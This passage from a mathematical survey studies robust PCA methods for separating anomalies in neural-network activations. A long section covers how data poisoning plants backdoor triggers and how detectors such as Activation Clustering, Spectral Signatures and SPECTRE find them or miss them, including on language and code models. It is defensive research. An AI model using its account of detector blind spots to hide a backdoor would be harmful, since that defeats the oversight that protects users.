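Rotating the coordinates changes neither the row lengths nor the singular values, so Outlier Pursuit flags the same tokens before and after a rotation. This removes PCP's main difficulty with a single rare feature. If k tokens have the feature av and M contains nothing else, putting it in L still costs a√k, but putting it in S now costs λak. S is cheaper when

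k < 1/λ²

The certificate argument we used for PCP shows that the optimum switches from S to L at exactly this point, whatever the direction v. Setting λ to 0.032 therefore makes 1,000 tokens the cutoff for "rare" for every direction, which no single λ could do with PCP.

The program also doesn't need the background to be spread over the coordinates. On the clean tokens, the dual certificate contains UVᵀ, and each row of the certificate must have length at most λ, whereas PCP limits each entry. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, so row i of UVᵀ is as long as row i of U, however V is distributed. A background direction along one coordinate violated PCP's conditions at every rank, but it is allowed here. The remaining condition is on tokens. If γ is the share of outliers, every row of U must have squared length at most μr/((1 − γ)N).

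### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues requires the outliers to make up a share γ such that

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr)

Outlier Pursuit with λ = 3/(7√(γN)) then finds the background subspace exactly and identifies every outlier that doesn't lie in it. This guarantee is deterministic, so the outliers can be at any tokens, have any size and direction, and even all be identical. The user needs only an upper bound on the number of outliers, because a λ based on a larger γ also works if that γ satisfies the inequality.

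The theorem doesn't guarantee the correct background at an outlying token. The optimal L usually has a nonzero row there, but its values depend on the penalties and don't recover the true background. Once we know the background subspace, we can still compute the part of the anomaly perpendicular to it.

The table shows how many of 100,000 tokens can be outliers when μ = 1. Once the number of outliers reaches the value in the last column, no method can separate them from the background without further assumptions.

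| Rank of background | Outliers allowed by Theorem 1 | Inseparable in general from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,923 | 50,000 |
| 16 | 462 | 5,883 |
| 100 | 74 | 991 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 50 |

At rank 2,000, roughly the effective rank of a residual stream of width 2,304, the guarantee covers only three outlier tokens. Because the limit is a share of the tokens, the number of outliers allowed grows with the amount of data. Ten million tokens with a background of rank 100 can include 7,432 outliers. Under the best-known PCP theorem, however, the maximum rank allowed falls as N grows.

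If one background pattern occurs on only k tokens, the parameter μ is so large that the theorem allows at most 9k/121 outliers. The guarantee therefore requires every background pattern to occur on at least 13 times as many tokens as there are outliers. In the earlier Llama example, 100 first tokens had massive activations and the background had rank 16. If that background is spread perfectly evenly over the other tokens, the theorem guarantees that Outlier Pursuit flags all 100, even after a rotation.

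### Outliers that share a direction

No method can always succeed when γ reaches 1/(r + 1). Suppose the tokens form r + 1 equal groups, the rows in each group are all multiples of one vector, and the r + 1 vectors are linearly independent. Any r of the groups span an r-dimensional subspace and leave the remaining group as outliers, so the data do not determine which group contains the outliers.

Outlier Pursuit can reach this limit. For outliers perpendicular to the background, Xu and colleagues prove that the program succeeds if and only if λ is at least the length of the longest row of U and at most 1/‖H‖. Here H is the matrix whose rows are the outliers scaled to length 1, and ‖H‖ is its largest singular value. If all outliers have the same direction, ‖H‖ = √(γN), and a suitable λ exists exactly when γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 1/(μr). With μ = 1 and rank 100, this allows 990 outliers, compared with 74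 in the general theorem.

Outliers with unrelated directions are much easier to separate. If their directions are random within the 2,204 dimensions perpendicular to a rank-100 background, ‖H‖ is only about 1 + √(γN/2204). The same exact condition then implies that some λ works even if about 94% of the tokens are outliers. Simulations by Xu and colleagues support this. With 400 points in 400 dimensions, the program succeeded with 100 random outliers at rank 20. It failed with identical outliers once the rank times the outlier share exceeded a constant.

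Lerman and Zhang (2026), in *The Sharp Phase Transition of Tyler's M-Estimator for Robust Subspace Recovery*, give a condition that covers both cases. They study an older method that repeatedly computes a weighted covariance matrix and gives less weight to tokens that fit the current estimate badly. It ignores the lengths of the rows, so huge activations have no more influence than small ones. They prove that it finds the background if

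- the number of clean tokens divided by r is at least the number of outliers divided by d − r, and
- no other subspace contains as many tokens per dimension as the background does.

When the outliers are in general position, meaning that they have no low-dimensional structure of their own, only the first requirement matters. It allows outliers to make up as much as 1 − r/d of the tokens, or 95.7% for rank 100 and width 2,304. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) notes that all known efficient algorithms need some extra assumption of this kind, about either the clean points or the outliers.

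This assumption excludes outliers that share a feature direction. If every outlier is a background row plus some amount of the same v, all N tokens lie in the r + 1 dimensions spanned by the background and v. The second requirement then becomes N/(r + 1) < (1 − γ)N/r, which simplifies to γ < 1/(r + 1). Anomalies that come from one mechanism in the network are therefore the hard case, even if the tokens otherwise have little in common.

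A more generous guarantee has the same problem. *Exact Recoverability of Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit with Tight Recovery Bounds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2015) shows that Outlier Pursuit can tolerate a constant share of outliers with a fixed weight, λ = 1/√(log N). The theorem assumes that N and d are of similar size and that the outliers meet an "ambiguity condition", stated in a supplement as an upper limit of √(log N)/4 on the largest singular value of the normalised outliers. For 100,000 tokens the limit is 0.85, but even a single outlier has a singular value of 1, so the theorem covers no outliers at this size.

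Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2015), in *Completing Low-Rank Matrices with Corrupted Samples from Few Coefficients in General Basis*, describe a failure with 10,000 samples and a background of rank 1,000. They corrupted about ten samples, all in the same coordinate, and the program classed them all as clean. They use the example to show that an incoherent background isn't enough when the rank is high. The fraction of corrupted samples is also almost exactly at the limit of 1/(r + 1), since the outliers put about ten samples in one extra dimension and the background has about ten per dimension.

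### Anomalies inside the background subspace

Theorem 1 makes an exception for outliers that lie in the background subspace. If an anomaly is a combination of the background's patterns, adding it to a clean row gives another row in the same subspace. The token then meets the definition of clean, and S can be zero in its row without increasing the rank of L.

Outlier Pursuit still reacts to such a token if the activation is extreme enough. With a perfectly spread background of rank 100 and the weight for 74 outliers (λ ≈ 0.050), if a token has one of the 100 patterns at f times its usual strength, the squared length of its row of U is about (99 + f²)/100,000. The program leaves the token's whole row in L as long as this is at most λ², which holds for f up to about 12. PCP absorbed a common feature at up to 13 times its usual strength, so penalising whole rows hardly helps against a backdoor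 that strongly activates an existing feature.

A larger background also hides more of a new direction. If the background subspace has rank r and the activations have d coordinates, an average of r/d of a random direction's squared length lies inside the subspace. With 2,304 coordinates, that is 4% at rank 100 and 87% at rank 2,000. The part outside may be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

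### Proving recovery without a known answer

The proofs for PCP construct a certificate that the true pair (L₀, S₀) is optimal. Here that pair usually isn't optimal, because the program assigns some background to the outlying rows. Xu and colleagues handle this with an "oracle problem", which is the same program with added constraints that the background lie in the true subspace and that only the truly outlying rows be treated as outliers.

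1. Require the rows of L to lie in the true background subspace and the rows of S to be zero at every clean token. Call the best pair under these constraints (L̂, Ŝ). On the clean tokens, L̂ must equal M, so it spans the whole background subspace.
2. Look for a matrix that certifies (L̂, Ŝ) as an optimum of the original program, which lacks the constraints. At each outlying token with a nonzero row in Ŝ, the certificate must equal λ times that row scaled to length 1. At every other token, its length must be at most λ.
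3. Start from ÛV̂ᵀ + λH, where Û and V̂ come from the SVD of L̂ and H contains the normalised rows of Ŝ. If the outliers are perpendicular to the background, this matrix already works. Otherwise, subtract two corrections, one for the part of H in the background subspace and one for the overlap between the two terms across tokens.
4. Check that the corrections are small enough. Let ψ be the largest share of any background pattern's squared length that falls on outlying tokens. The second correction is an infinite series that converges if ψ < 1, and the recommended λ keeps ψ below 1/4.

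The size limits in step 2 give a lower and an upper bound on λ. Both can hold if

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ (1 − ψ)²/((3 − ψ)²μr)

Setting ψ = 1/4 gives the constant 9/121. If the certificate satisfies its bounds strictly, every optimum of the original program has the right subspace and outliers, though the optima may differ in how they split the outlying rows.

### Noise

For noisy data, Xu and colleagues let L + S differ from M by up to ε in Frobenius norm, where ε is at least the size of the noise. Theorem 2 requires γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(1024μr), which lowers the number of outliers allowed at rank 100 from 74 to eight. Under this condition, the program's L is within 10√N·ε of a matrix with the correct subspace, and its S is within 9√N·ε of one with the correct outliers. With 100,000 tokens and noise at 1% of the background's norm, the bound on L's error is about 32 times the background's norm, which is too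 loose to be useful. The corresponding bound for PCP has the same weakness.

Xu and colleagues got more encouraging results in simulations with five outliers among 400 points and a background of rank 5. They ran the program for noiseless data on noisy data, and counted a run as successful if every outlier had a longer row in S than every clean point. Runs succeeded when the noise on each clean point was at most 0.3 times the outliers' distance from the background if the outliers were identical, and at most 0.7 times if they were random.

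They also mixed 220 images of handwritten ones with 11 of sevens and ranked the images by the length of their rows in S. All the sevens stood out, but so did two of the ones, which were in unusual handwriting. For activations, the ranking would likewise find tokens that fit the background badly, whether or not the reason is interesting.

### Storing a row or fitting it

A recent application to language models, *D-SLR* (Szolnoky, 2026), aims instead to compress embedding tables, which contain one row for each item in the vocabulary. A token's row is its starting vector in the residual stream. The table of Gemma 3 270M has 262,144 rows and 640 columns and makes up 63% of the model's parameters. Both models in the study also use the table to turn the last layer's output into predictions.

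The usual way to compress such a table is a truncated SVD, which keeps only the largest singular values. Szolnoky also allows S to have up to k nonzero rows and asks for the smallest squared error:

minimise ‖M − L − S‖²_F subject to rank(L) ≤ r and at most k nonzero rows in S

D-SLR adds the restriction that it must store each row either whole in S or approximately in L, never splitting a row between them. This can't increase the smallest possible error. For any permitted L and S, let K be a set of k rows that contains every nonzero row of S.

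1. The squared error is a sum over rows, so it is at least the error on the rows outside K.
2. S is zero on those rows, so their error is the distance between M and L there. Deleting rows can't raise the rank of L, so the truncated SVD of the remaining rows of M has an error at least as small.
3. Storing the rows in K whole and using that truncated SVD for the others achieves exactly this error, with no overlap.

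The version without overlap also needs rk fewer numbers, because L doesn't have to describe the k stored rows. The proof fails for PCP's entrywise S, because setting single entries of L to zero can raise its rank. Storing an outlying token's whole row removes the need to decide which part is background, but it doesn't resolve that ambiguity.

To choose the rows, D-SLR first flags the half of the table that fits a low-rank approximation worst and computes a basis from the other half. For each rank, it then sorts all rows by how much of them lies outside the basis. Flagging keeps the rows that the basis should leave out from influencing it. Without this step, the share of 945 synthetic matrices on which D-SLR came within 1% of the best method's score fell from 100% to 61%. In tall tables, storing a row takes far fewer parameters than adding a rank. For Gemma, one extra rank takes about as many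 parameters as 411 stored rows.

### An error floor for any matrix

Szolnoky also derives a lower bound on the error that holds for every matrix, without incoherence or any other assumption. Let T(j) be the sum of the squared singular values of M after the first j, and let R(k) be the sum of its k largest squared row lengths. For every choice of k rows,

error ≥ max{T(r + k), T(r) − R(k), 0}

The bound includes T(r + k) because L + S has rank at most r + k and therefore can't be closer to M than the best approximation of that rank. It includes T(r) − R(k) because storing a row can't reduce the error by more than the row's squared length. One SVD of M and the lengths of M's rows are enough to compute the bound for every r and k.

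The lower bound can be zero even when the true error isn't, for instance when a few very long rows make R(k) larger than T(r). Szolnoky therefore splits the rows into blocks, bounds the error in each, and takes the smallest total over all ways of dividing the k stored rows among the blocks. Each block may use its own best subspace, so the total still can't exceed the true error.

D-SLR compares solutions of different sizes using a score, the error plus a fixed penalty for each stored number. The lower bound on the error gives a lower bound on this score, and no other rank or set of rows could improve the score by more than the gap between this bound and the chosen solution's score. On the synthetic matrices, the median gap was 32% with the simple bound and 1.7% with the bound that uses blocks. The largest gap with blocks was 20.5%.

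### Results on embedding tables

Szolnoky compressed the tables of Gemma 3 270M and Llama 3.2 1B, weighting the errors by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. For both models and at every size tested, D-SLR had a lower weighted error than the truncated SVD, increased the loss on new text by less and changed fewer predictions. With half of the Gemma table's parameters, it changed about a tenth as many predictions as the truncated SVD, and with 90% of them it changed none. D-SLR's error exceeded the lower bound by less than a quarter of its improvement over the truncated SVD.

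Outlier Pursuit came close to D-SLR on Gemma at most sizes after Szolnoky refitted its low-rank part. It took 174 SVDs and about 70 minutes, while D-SLR took three SVDs and one minute.

An even simpler rule, storing the rows with the largest weighted length, matched D-SLR when few parameters were available and was slightly worse when there were many. The weighting tends to make the rows of frequent tokens long, so many of the stored rows may belong to common words, which must be represented accurately for the model to perform well, rather than to anomalies.

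### Good approximation and correct recovery

D-SLR's certificate can prove that a solution has the lowest possible error, but unlike the dual certificate of Outlier Pursuit, it does not prove that the solution has found the true background. Suppose two tokens have the row (1, 1, 1, 1) and two have the row (1, −1, 1, −1). With rank 1 and two stored rows, D-SLR can store either pair and fit the other. The error is zero either way, so the floor certifies both solutions as optimal, although every token that is stored in one is background in the other. This is the case of r + 1 equal groups with r = 1, where no method can tell which pair is the background.

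A recovery theorem excludes such cases by assuming that a true background exists, that it is spread over enough tokens, and that the outliers are rare enough. A researcher can't check these assumptions from M alone. The approximation certificate can be computed for any activation matrix, including one with a long tail of ordinary variation, but it only bounds how much smaller the error could be. To treat the stored rows as anomalies, the researcher would need separate evidence that the remaining rows represent normal behaviour.

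## Poisoned training examples that share a trigger

Anomalies are hard for Outlier Pursuit to separate when they share a direction, and data poisoning tends to produce such anomalies. An attacker adds mislabelled examples to a training set, all containing the same trigger, such as a coloured pixel in a photograph or an odd word in a film review. The trained network classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but assigns any input that contains the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, called the target class. The defender has the network and the training set, but doesn't know the trigger, the target class or which examples are poisoned.

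### Splitting each class in two

One of the first defences based on activations came from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reasoned that a clean example and a poisoned one can get the same label for different reasons, and that the difference should be visible inside the network. Their method, Activation Clustering, has four steps:

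1. Train the network on the untrusted data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example.
2. Separate the examples by label and reduce each activation to ten numbers. For this they used independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent directions.
3. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres.
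4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the cluster and let it classify the cluster's examples. Clean examples mostly get their given label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.

Step 4 is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.

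The tests used handwritten digits at poison rates of 10%, 15% and 33%, traffic signs at 15% and 33%, and film reviews at 10%. The method identified poisoned examples with close to 100% accuracy in every test. Clustering the digits' raw pixels instead gave 59% accuracy at the 10% rate, so the high accuracy depends on the network's representation. The method also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, although k-means could have split that class by digit.

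### One extra singular value

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use one singular vector instead of clustering. For each class, they subtract the mean activation, compute the top right singular vector v of the resulting matrix, and score each example by its squared projection onto v. They remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and retrain the network.

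They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The method usually removed all, or all but a few, of the poisoned images. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the trigger worked only 2% of the time, down from 74%.

Their measurements of the singular values show what the poison does to the matrix:

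| Class | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, clean | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds plus poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats, clean | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats plus poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both poisoned classes, the second and third singular values are within 3% of the clean class's first and second. The poison added one large singular value and barely changed the next ones, as a rank-1 block would.

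### When the block is cheaper as background

Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 examples in a class are poisoned, and that each one departs from the background by the same vector av, where v is a new direction of unit length. Under Outlier Pursuit, the costs are the same as for a single rare feature: about a√250 ≈ 15.8a in L and 250λa in S. Whatever the strength a, the block is cheaper as background if

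λ > 1/√250 ≈ 0.063

A smaller λ would put the block in S, but if λ is too small, clean examples go there too. For a background of rank r spread evenly over the 4,750 clean examples, λ must be at least √(r/4,750). λ can satisfy both limits only if r is at most 19. The general theorem for Outlier Pursuit is stricter, and covers data with 5% outliers only when the background has rank 1. The singular values of the clean examples above fall off slowly, so a real class probably has a background of much higher rank.

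PCP's entrywise penalty is even less suitable. At the standard weight, in a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction taken alone goes entirely into L once it occurs on about 0.4% of the examples, or 20 examples in this class.

In both programs, the more examples share a direction, the better the block fits the background component. When k examples share the shift av, the block's singular value, a√k, is large, so a spectral method searches the top singular directions for the anomaly. This method allows a common pattern to be anomalous, but it assumes that no direction in the clean data is as strong. That assumption would often be false for a language model's residual stream, where massive activations can dominate the first component.

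### Changing which examples are pooled

The poisoned images are 5% of their class but only 0.5% of all 50,000 training images. Suppose a researcher calls a pattern rare if it occurs on fewer than 2% of the rows, and sets λ to 1/√(0.02N) so that Outlier Pursuit uses this cutoff. The result then depends on which examples are in the matrix:

| Examples in the matrix | Poisoned share | λ | Cost in L | Cost in S | Cheaper as |
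|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target class, 5,000 | 5% | 0.100 | 15.8a | 25.0a | Background |
| All ten classes, 50,000 | 0.5% | 0.032 | 15.8a | 7.9a | Anomaly |

The answer changes at 12,500 examples, even though the poisoned rows stay the same. The entrywise version of PCP would still put a random direction in the background, because 0.5% is above its 0.4% limit.

Pooling the classes also adds the other classes' background. If all ten classes use the same patterns, the highest rank at which some λ works rises from 19 to 199. But if each class has its own patterns, each pattern still appears in only about 5,000 examples, and the limit stays at 19 per class.

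Poisoned examples are also hard to separate because they resemble the class they came from. Chen and colleagues plotted poisoned digits together with clean ones and found the poisoned activations close to those of their original class. A truck labelled as a deer is unusual among deer, but the pooled matrix also contains 5,000 real trucks, so the part of its activation that represents "truck" is common and goes into L. Only the part due to the trigger remains rare. A poisoned example is anomalous largely because its content doesn't match its label, and the activation matrix doesn't contain the labels. Both 2018 methods use the labels by analysing each class separately.

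### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the top singular direction separates the groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, below one half. Let μ_D and μ_W be the mean activations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

A cutoff then exists along the top direction with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples before it. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the number of clean examples beyond the cutoff can still be almost as large as the total number of poisoned examples.

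The proof uses the covariance of the mixture. Mixing the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² to the variance along the line between their means. When this added variance is several times σ², no direction far from that line has as much variance, so the top singular vector must lie close to it.

The spectral condition becomes harder to meet as poison gets rarer, whereas Outlier Pursuit's guarantee sets an upper limit on the share of outliers and requires no minimum distance.

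| Poisoned share of the matrix | Distance needed by the spectral condition | Highest background rank for Outlier Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 9 |
| 5% | 11σ | 19 |
| 1% | 24σ | 99 |
| 0.5% | 35σ | 199 |

The last column is for the favourable case used above, with an evenly spread background and a poison direction perpendicular to it.

The spectral condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the 2018 experiments probably didn't meet it. Adding the poisoned planes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2. If there were 500 of them, the number needed to install the backdoor reliably, the means of the clean and poisoned examples were about 68 apart. The squared distance is then about 4,600, but the condition requires at least 18,800. For the cars labelled as cats, the squared distance is about 6,500 and the condition requires about 13,700. The method still removed nearly all of the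 poison at this poisoning rate.

### Measuring distance against the clean spread

In the condition, σ² is the largest variance in any direction, even if the clean data vary little in the direction that separates the poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that poison commonly sits in such low-variance directions, where the top singular vector misses it. Their method rescales the data first:

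1. Project the target class's activations onto their top k singular directions. The method tries many values of k and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust estimator, designed to tolerate a small share of corrupted data.
3. Whiten the data, which means rescaling them so that the clean examples have variance of about 1 in every direction.
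4. Score each example and remove the highest scorers, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones.

The projection is needed because robust estimation of a covariance in d dimensions takes on the order of d² examples, and here there were about 5,000 examples with 4,096 coordinates each. The score in step 4 is a compromise between an example's squared length and its squared projection onto the top direction. If h is the whitened activation and Σ the covariance of all the whitened data, it is

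hᵀQh / trace(Q), with Q = exp(4(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1))

Directions in which the whitened data still have extra variance get more weight, but the score doesn't depend on a single one of them.

For a trigger of one pixel, the table shows how often the retrained network still obeyed it, with the number of poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones:

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
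|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older methods removed mostly clean images, which made the problem worse. The clustering column is for a variant that removes a fixed number of random examples from one cluster, so it doesn't directly test the 2018 procedure. Spectral Signatures also did much worse at 250 images than in its original paper, which used other triggers and classes. In tests with triggers on correctly labelled images, SPECTRE found all of the poisoned examples, even when there were only 62.

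The robust estimate matters as much as the whitening. Of 125 poisoned images, whitening with the ordinary covariance found 51, and whitening with the robust covariance found 124. The poisoned images inflate the ordinary covariance along the direction that separates them from clean images, so whitening with it shrinks that separation.

SPECTRE models the background as a distribution with a different spread in each direction, whereas PCP models it as a subspace. An anomaly can therefore lie inside the background's subspace and still stand out, provided that clean examples vary little in the anomaly's direction. However, the guarantee for the robust estimator requires the clean data to be Gaussian, and the method failed for some values of k because the real data weren't close enough to Gaussian.

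### What later evaluations found

More recent tests show how much the two 2018 methods depend on the share of examples that are poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. All the poisoned examples go into one class, so they make up a far higher share of that class. The spectral score in the table is the probability that a poisoned example ranks above a clean one, where 0.5 is chance.

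| Share of training set | Share of target class | Spectral score | Poison flagged by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 92% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, the trigger worked 97% of the time, yet both detectors failed. The class mean then lies halfway between the clean and poisoned examples, so the squared projection is the same for both. Clustering flagged nothing, probably because Tamang had set it to ignore any cluster with more than 35% of its class. On chest X-rays with only two classes, clustering found over 99% of the poisoned examples at every rate.

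Results on language models are mixed. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on question-answering data with 10% poison. A method that clusters hidden states found at least 98% of the poisoned examples, but it also discarded 0.8 to 4.4 clean examples for each poisoned one. It became unreliable when poison was very rare or made up more than half of the data. Their own method, which scores each example's gradient separately, found all the poisoned examples at every rate from 1% to 90%, with some false alarms.

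Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested models that write summaries of code. This task has no classes to separate, so the background is more varied. When 1% of the training examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on average after a defence that used one to three singular vectors, and 11% of the time when the defence used ten or more. This fits the separation condition, since rare poison adds too little variance to reach the top direction. At 5% and 10% poison, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. On the newer Qwen2.5-Coder with 1% poison, using 50 vectors reduced the attack's success rate to 12.5% for one kind of trigger and 50% for another, and had no effect on a third.

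The clearest evidence that these methods detect a shared direction is that they perform poorly when the poison has no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested them on training sets in which some of the example programs were insecure but their descriptions looked ordinary. Even with 20% of the examples poisoned, the best F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.34 for Spectral Signatures and 0.40 for Activation Clustering. A static analyser, which searches the code for known vulnerabilities and doesn't use activations, reached 0.70.

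## Features in superposition: sparse in a dictionary, dense in the coordinates

A backdoor trigger adds one direction to a few rows of the activation matrix. The ordinary content of the matrix may be a sum of thousands of directions, each active on few tokens. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. This works because only a few features are active on any one token.

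For example, three features can share two coordinates if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (0, 1), f₂ = (0.87, −0.5), f₃ = (−0.87, −0.5)

Suppose only f₂ is active, with strength 2. The activation is (1.73, −1), and its inner products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all three features are active, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the same procedure returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No procedure could guarantee the right answer from the activation alone, because the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation.

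### Full rank and almost no zeros

Let D be a dictionary with one unit direction per row, and let Z hold the codes, meaning the strength of every feature on every token. If features account for everything in the layer, then M = ZD. Take 100,000 tokens, 2,304 coordinates and 16,384 features with random directions, 64 of them active on each token:

| Matrix | Size | Nonzero entries | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
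| Codes Z | 100,000 × 16,384 | 0.39% | 16,384 |
| Dictionary D | 16,384 × 2,304 | 100% | 2,304 |
| Activations M = ZD | 100,000 × 2,304 | 100% | 2,304 |

Each entry of M is a sum of 64 products and is zero only if they cancel, so M has no sparsity for S to capture. M also has full rank, while the theorem for random errors covers rank 17 at most. Keeping only the strongest directions doesn't help. If the features fire independently and equally often, then with enough tokens and the column means subtracted, the largest singular value is only about 2.2 times the smallest.

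PCP still divides such a matrix between L and S, except in perfectly balanced cases, but nothing in the program makes the division follow the features. When M has full rank, PCP can leave everything in L only if no entry of UVᵀ exceeds λ in size. The squared entries average 1/N, which equals λ² at the standard weight, so some entry exceeds λ unless all have the same size. PCP can put everything in S only if λ times the matrix of M's signs has no singular value above 1. The squared singular values of that matrix average 1, so the largest exceeds 1 unless all are equal.

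### Putting the dictionary into the program

If we know D, we can penalise the codes instead of the coordinates:

minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖Z‖₁ subject to L + ZD = M

Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2012), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, analysed this program as a way to find unusual traffic in backbone networks, where the measurements mix many flows. PCP is the special case in which D is the identity matrix. Without L, the problem becomes compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.

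A feature in the dictionary now adds the same amount to the objective regardless of how many coordinates its direction involves. If M contains only one feature, that feature goes in the sparse part when it is active on fewer than 1/λ² tokens and in L when it is active on more. This threshold is the same as in Outlier Pursuit and doesn't depend on the feature's direction, but here the codes also identify the feature.

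Two things can prevent a unique answer, even when we know which codes are nonzero and which patterns the background uses. Let H be any matrix that is zero wherever Z is zero.

- HD could be zero although H isn't, as when f₁, f₂ and f₃ cancel. Adding H to Z would then change nothing we can observe.
- HD could lie in the background's tangent space T(L). We could then move it from ZD to L.

Mardani and colleagues prove that, given this information, the split is unique exactly when neither happens. To prove that the convex program recovers the split, they need stronger versions of both conditions. One concerns how much D changes the lengths of sparse codes, measured by the restricted isometry constant δ_k. This is the smallest number such that, after a common rescaling, the squared length of hD is within a factor of 1 ± δ_k of that of h for every h with at most k nonzero entries. The other concerns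 the overlap between T(L) and the matrices HD, measured by the cosine κ of the smallest angle between them, so κ is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they share a nonzero matrix.

Suppose that each token has at most k active features, that each feature fires on at most k tokens, and that Z has s nonzero entries in total. D must also have perpendicular columns of equal length, which a change of coordinates can arrange if D has full rank. Mardani and colleagues prove that some λ gives exact recovery if

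(1 − κ)²(1 − δ_k) > ω

(1 + α)·[ξ√s·(1 + β)/(1 − β) + κ√(r(1 + δ_k))] < 1

Here ξ is the largest absolute entry of UVᵀDᵀ. It is small when every background row needs many dictionary directions to describe it. ω, α and β grow with the overlaps and with r, s and k. One term in ω is √2·kθ, where θ is the largest absolute cosine between two dictionary directions.

For our 16,384 random directions, θ is about 0.12. Since √2·kθ must be below 1, k can be at most 5. No token could have more than five active features, and no feature could fire on more than five of the 100,000 tokens. The second inequality also limits the rank to at most 12, because a random direction has on average r/d of its squared length inside the background's subspace, which makes κ at least about √(r/d).

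Rambhatla, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dictionary-Based Generalization of Robust PCA*, remove the limit on how many tokens a feature may fire on. Their theorem instead limits the total number of nonzero codes:

s ≤ (1 − κ)²N/(2r)

A suitable λ also exists only if κ is below 1/(1 + √r), even for the best-behaved dictionary. With random directions in 2,304 dimensions, this condition rules out ranks above 41. At rank 16, the theorem allows at most about 2,600 nonzero codes among 100,000 tokens, but with 64 active features per token there are 6.4 million.

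Z has too many nonzero entries to stay within this limit if it holds all the features. Keeping only the rare features in D would reduce that number, but L would then have to hold thousands of common features in superposition, so its rank would be too high.

These are worst-case conditions, and the program does better in simulations. Rambhatla and colleagues generated 100 samples with 100 coordinates each and tried dictionaries of 5 and 150 directions. Recovery still succeeded at sparsity levels far above the theorem's limit, although they used the best of 100 values of λ in each trial.

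The original application was finding a material in an aerial image from its known spectrum, which needs only a small dictionary. The equivalent for a network would be searching for a few suspected feature directions. With a small dictionary, one could multiply M by the pseudo-inverse of D and run ordinary PCP on the result. In the simulations, this shortcut worked only when the background's rank was below the number of dictionary directions. Otherwise, the multiplied background fills the whole smaller space and is no longer low-rank. The program that keeps L and ZD separate doesn't have this problem.

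### When a background direction is also a feature

Suppose one dictionary direction lies in the background's subspace. If H's only nonzero entry is for that feature at token i, HD lies in T(L) for the same reason as with an anomaly that fills a whole row, so κ equals 1 and the split is no longer unique. For example, if the background consists of multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1) and the dictionary contains the same direction, a row of (5, 5, 5, 5) could be five units of background, or one unit of background plus four of the feature.

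For dictionaries with more directions than coordinates, the recovery theorem of Rambhatla and colleagues requires that no direction have more than half of its squared length inside the background's subspace, and the limit is usually much lower. If one direction exceeds the limit, the theorem doesn't apply, even if the corresponding feature is never active. An SAE's dictionary is likely to violate this condition because its dense latents represent much of what PCP would treat as background.

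Suppose a feature has the same strength on all 100,000 tokens except one, where it is stronger, and λ is 0.032, so that "rare" means fewer than 1,000 tokens. The program leaves the unusual token entirely in L until the feature's strength there reaches about ten times its normal level (λ√N). Knowing the dictionary therefore barely helps with a backdoor that strongly activates a common feature. Deleting background directions from D restores uniqueness if the remaining directions are far enough from the background, but it assigns all activity along the deleted directions to L.

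### Random measurements of both parts

Another extension of PCP also recovers the two parts from fewer numbers than they contain. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2012), in *Compressive Principal Component Pursuit*, observe only random weighted sums of all the entries of L + S. Exact recovery is very likely if the number of sums is at least

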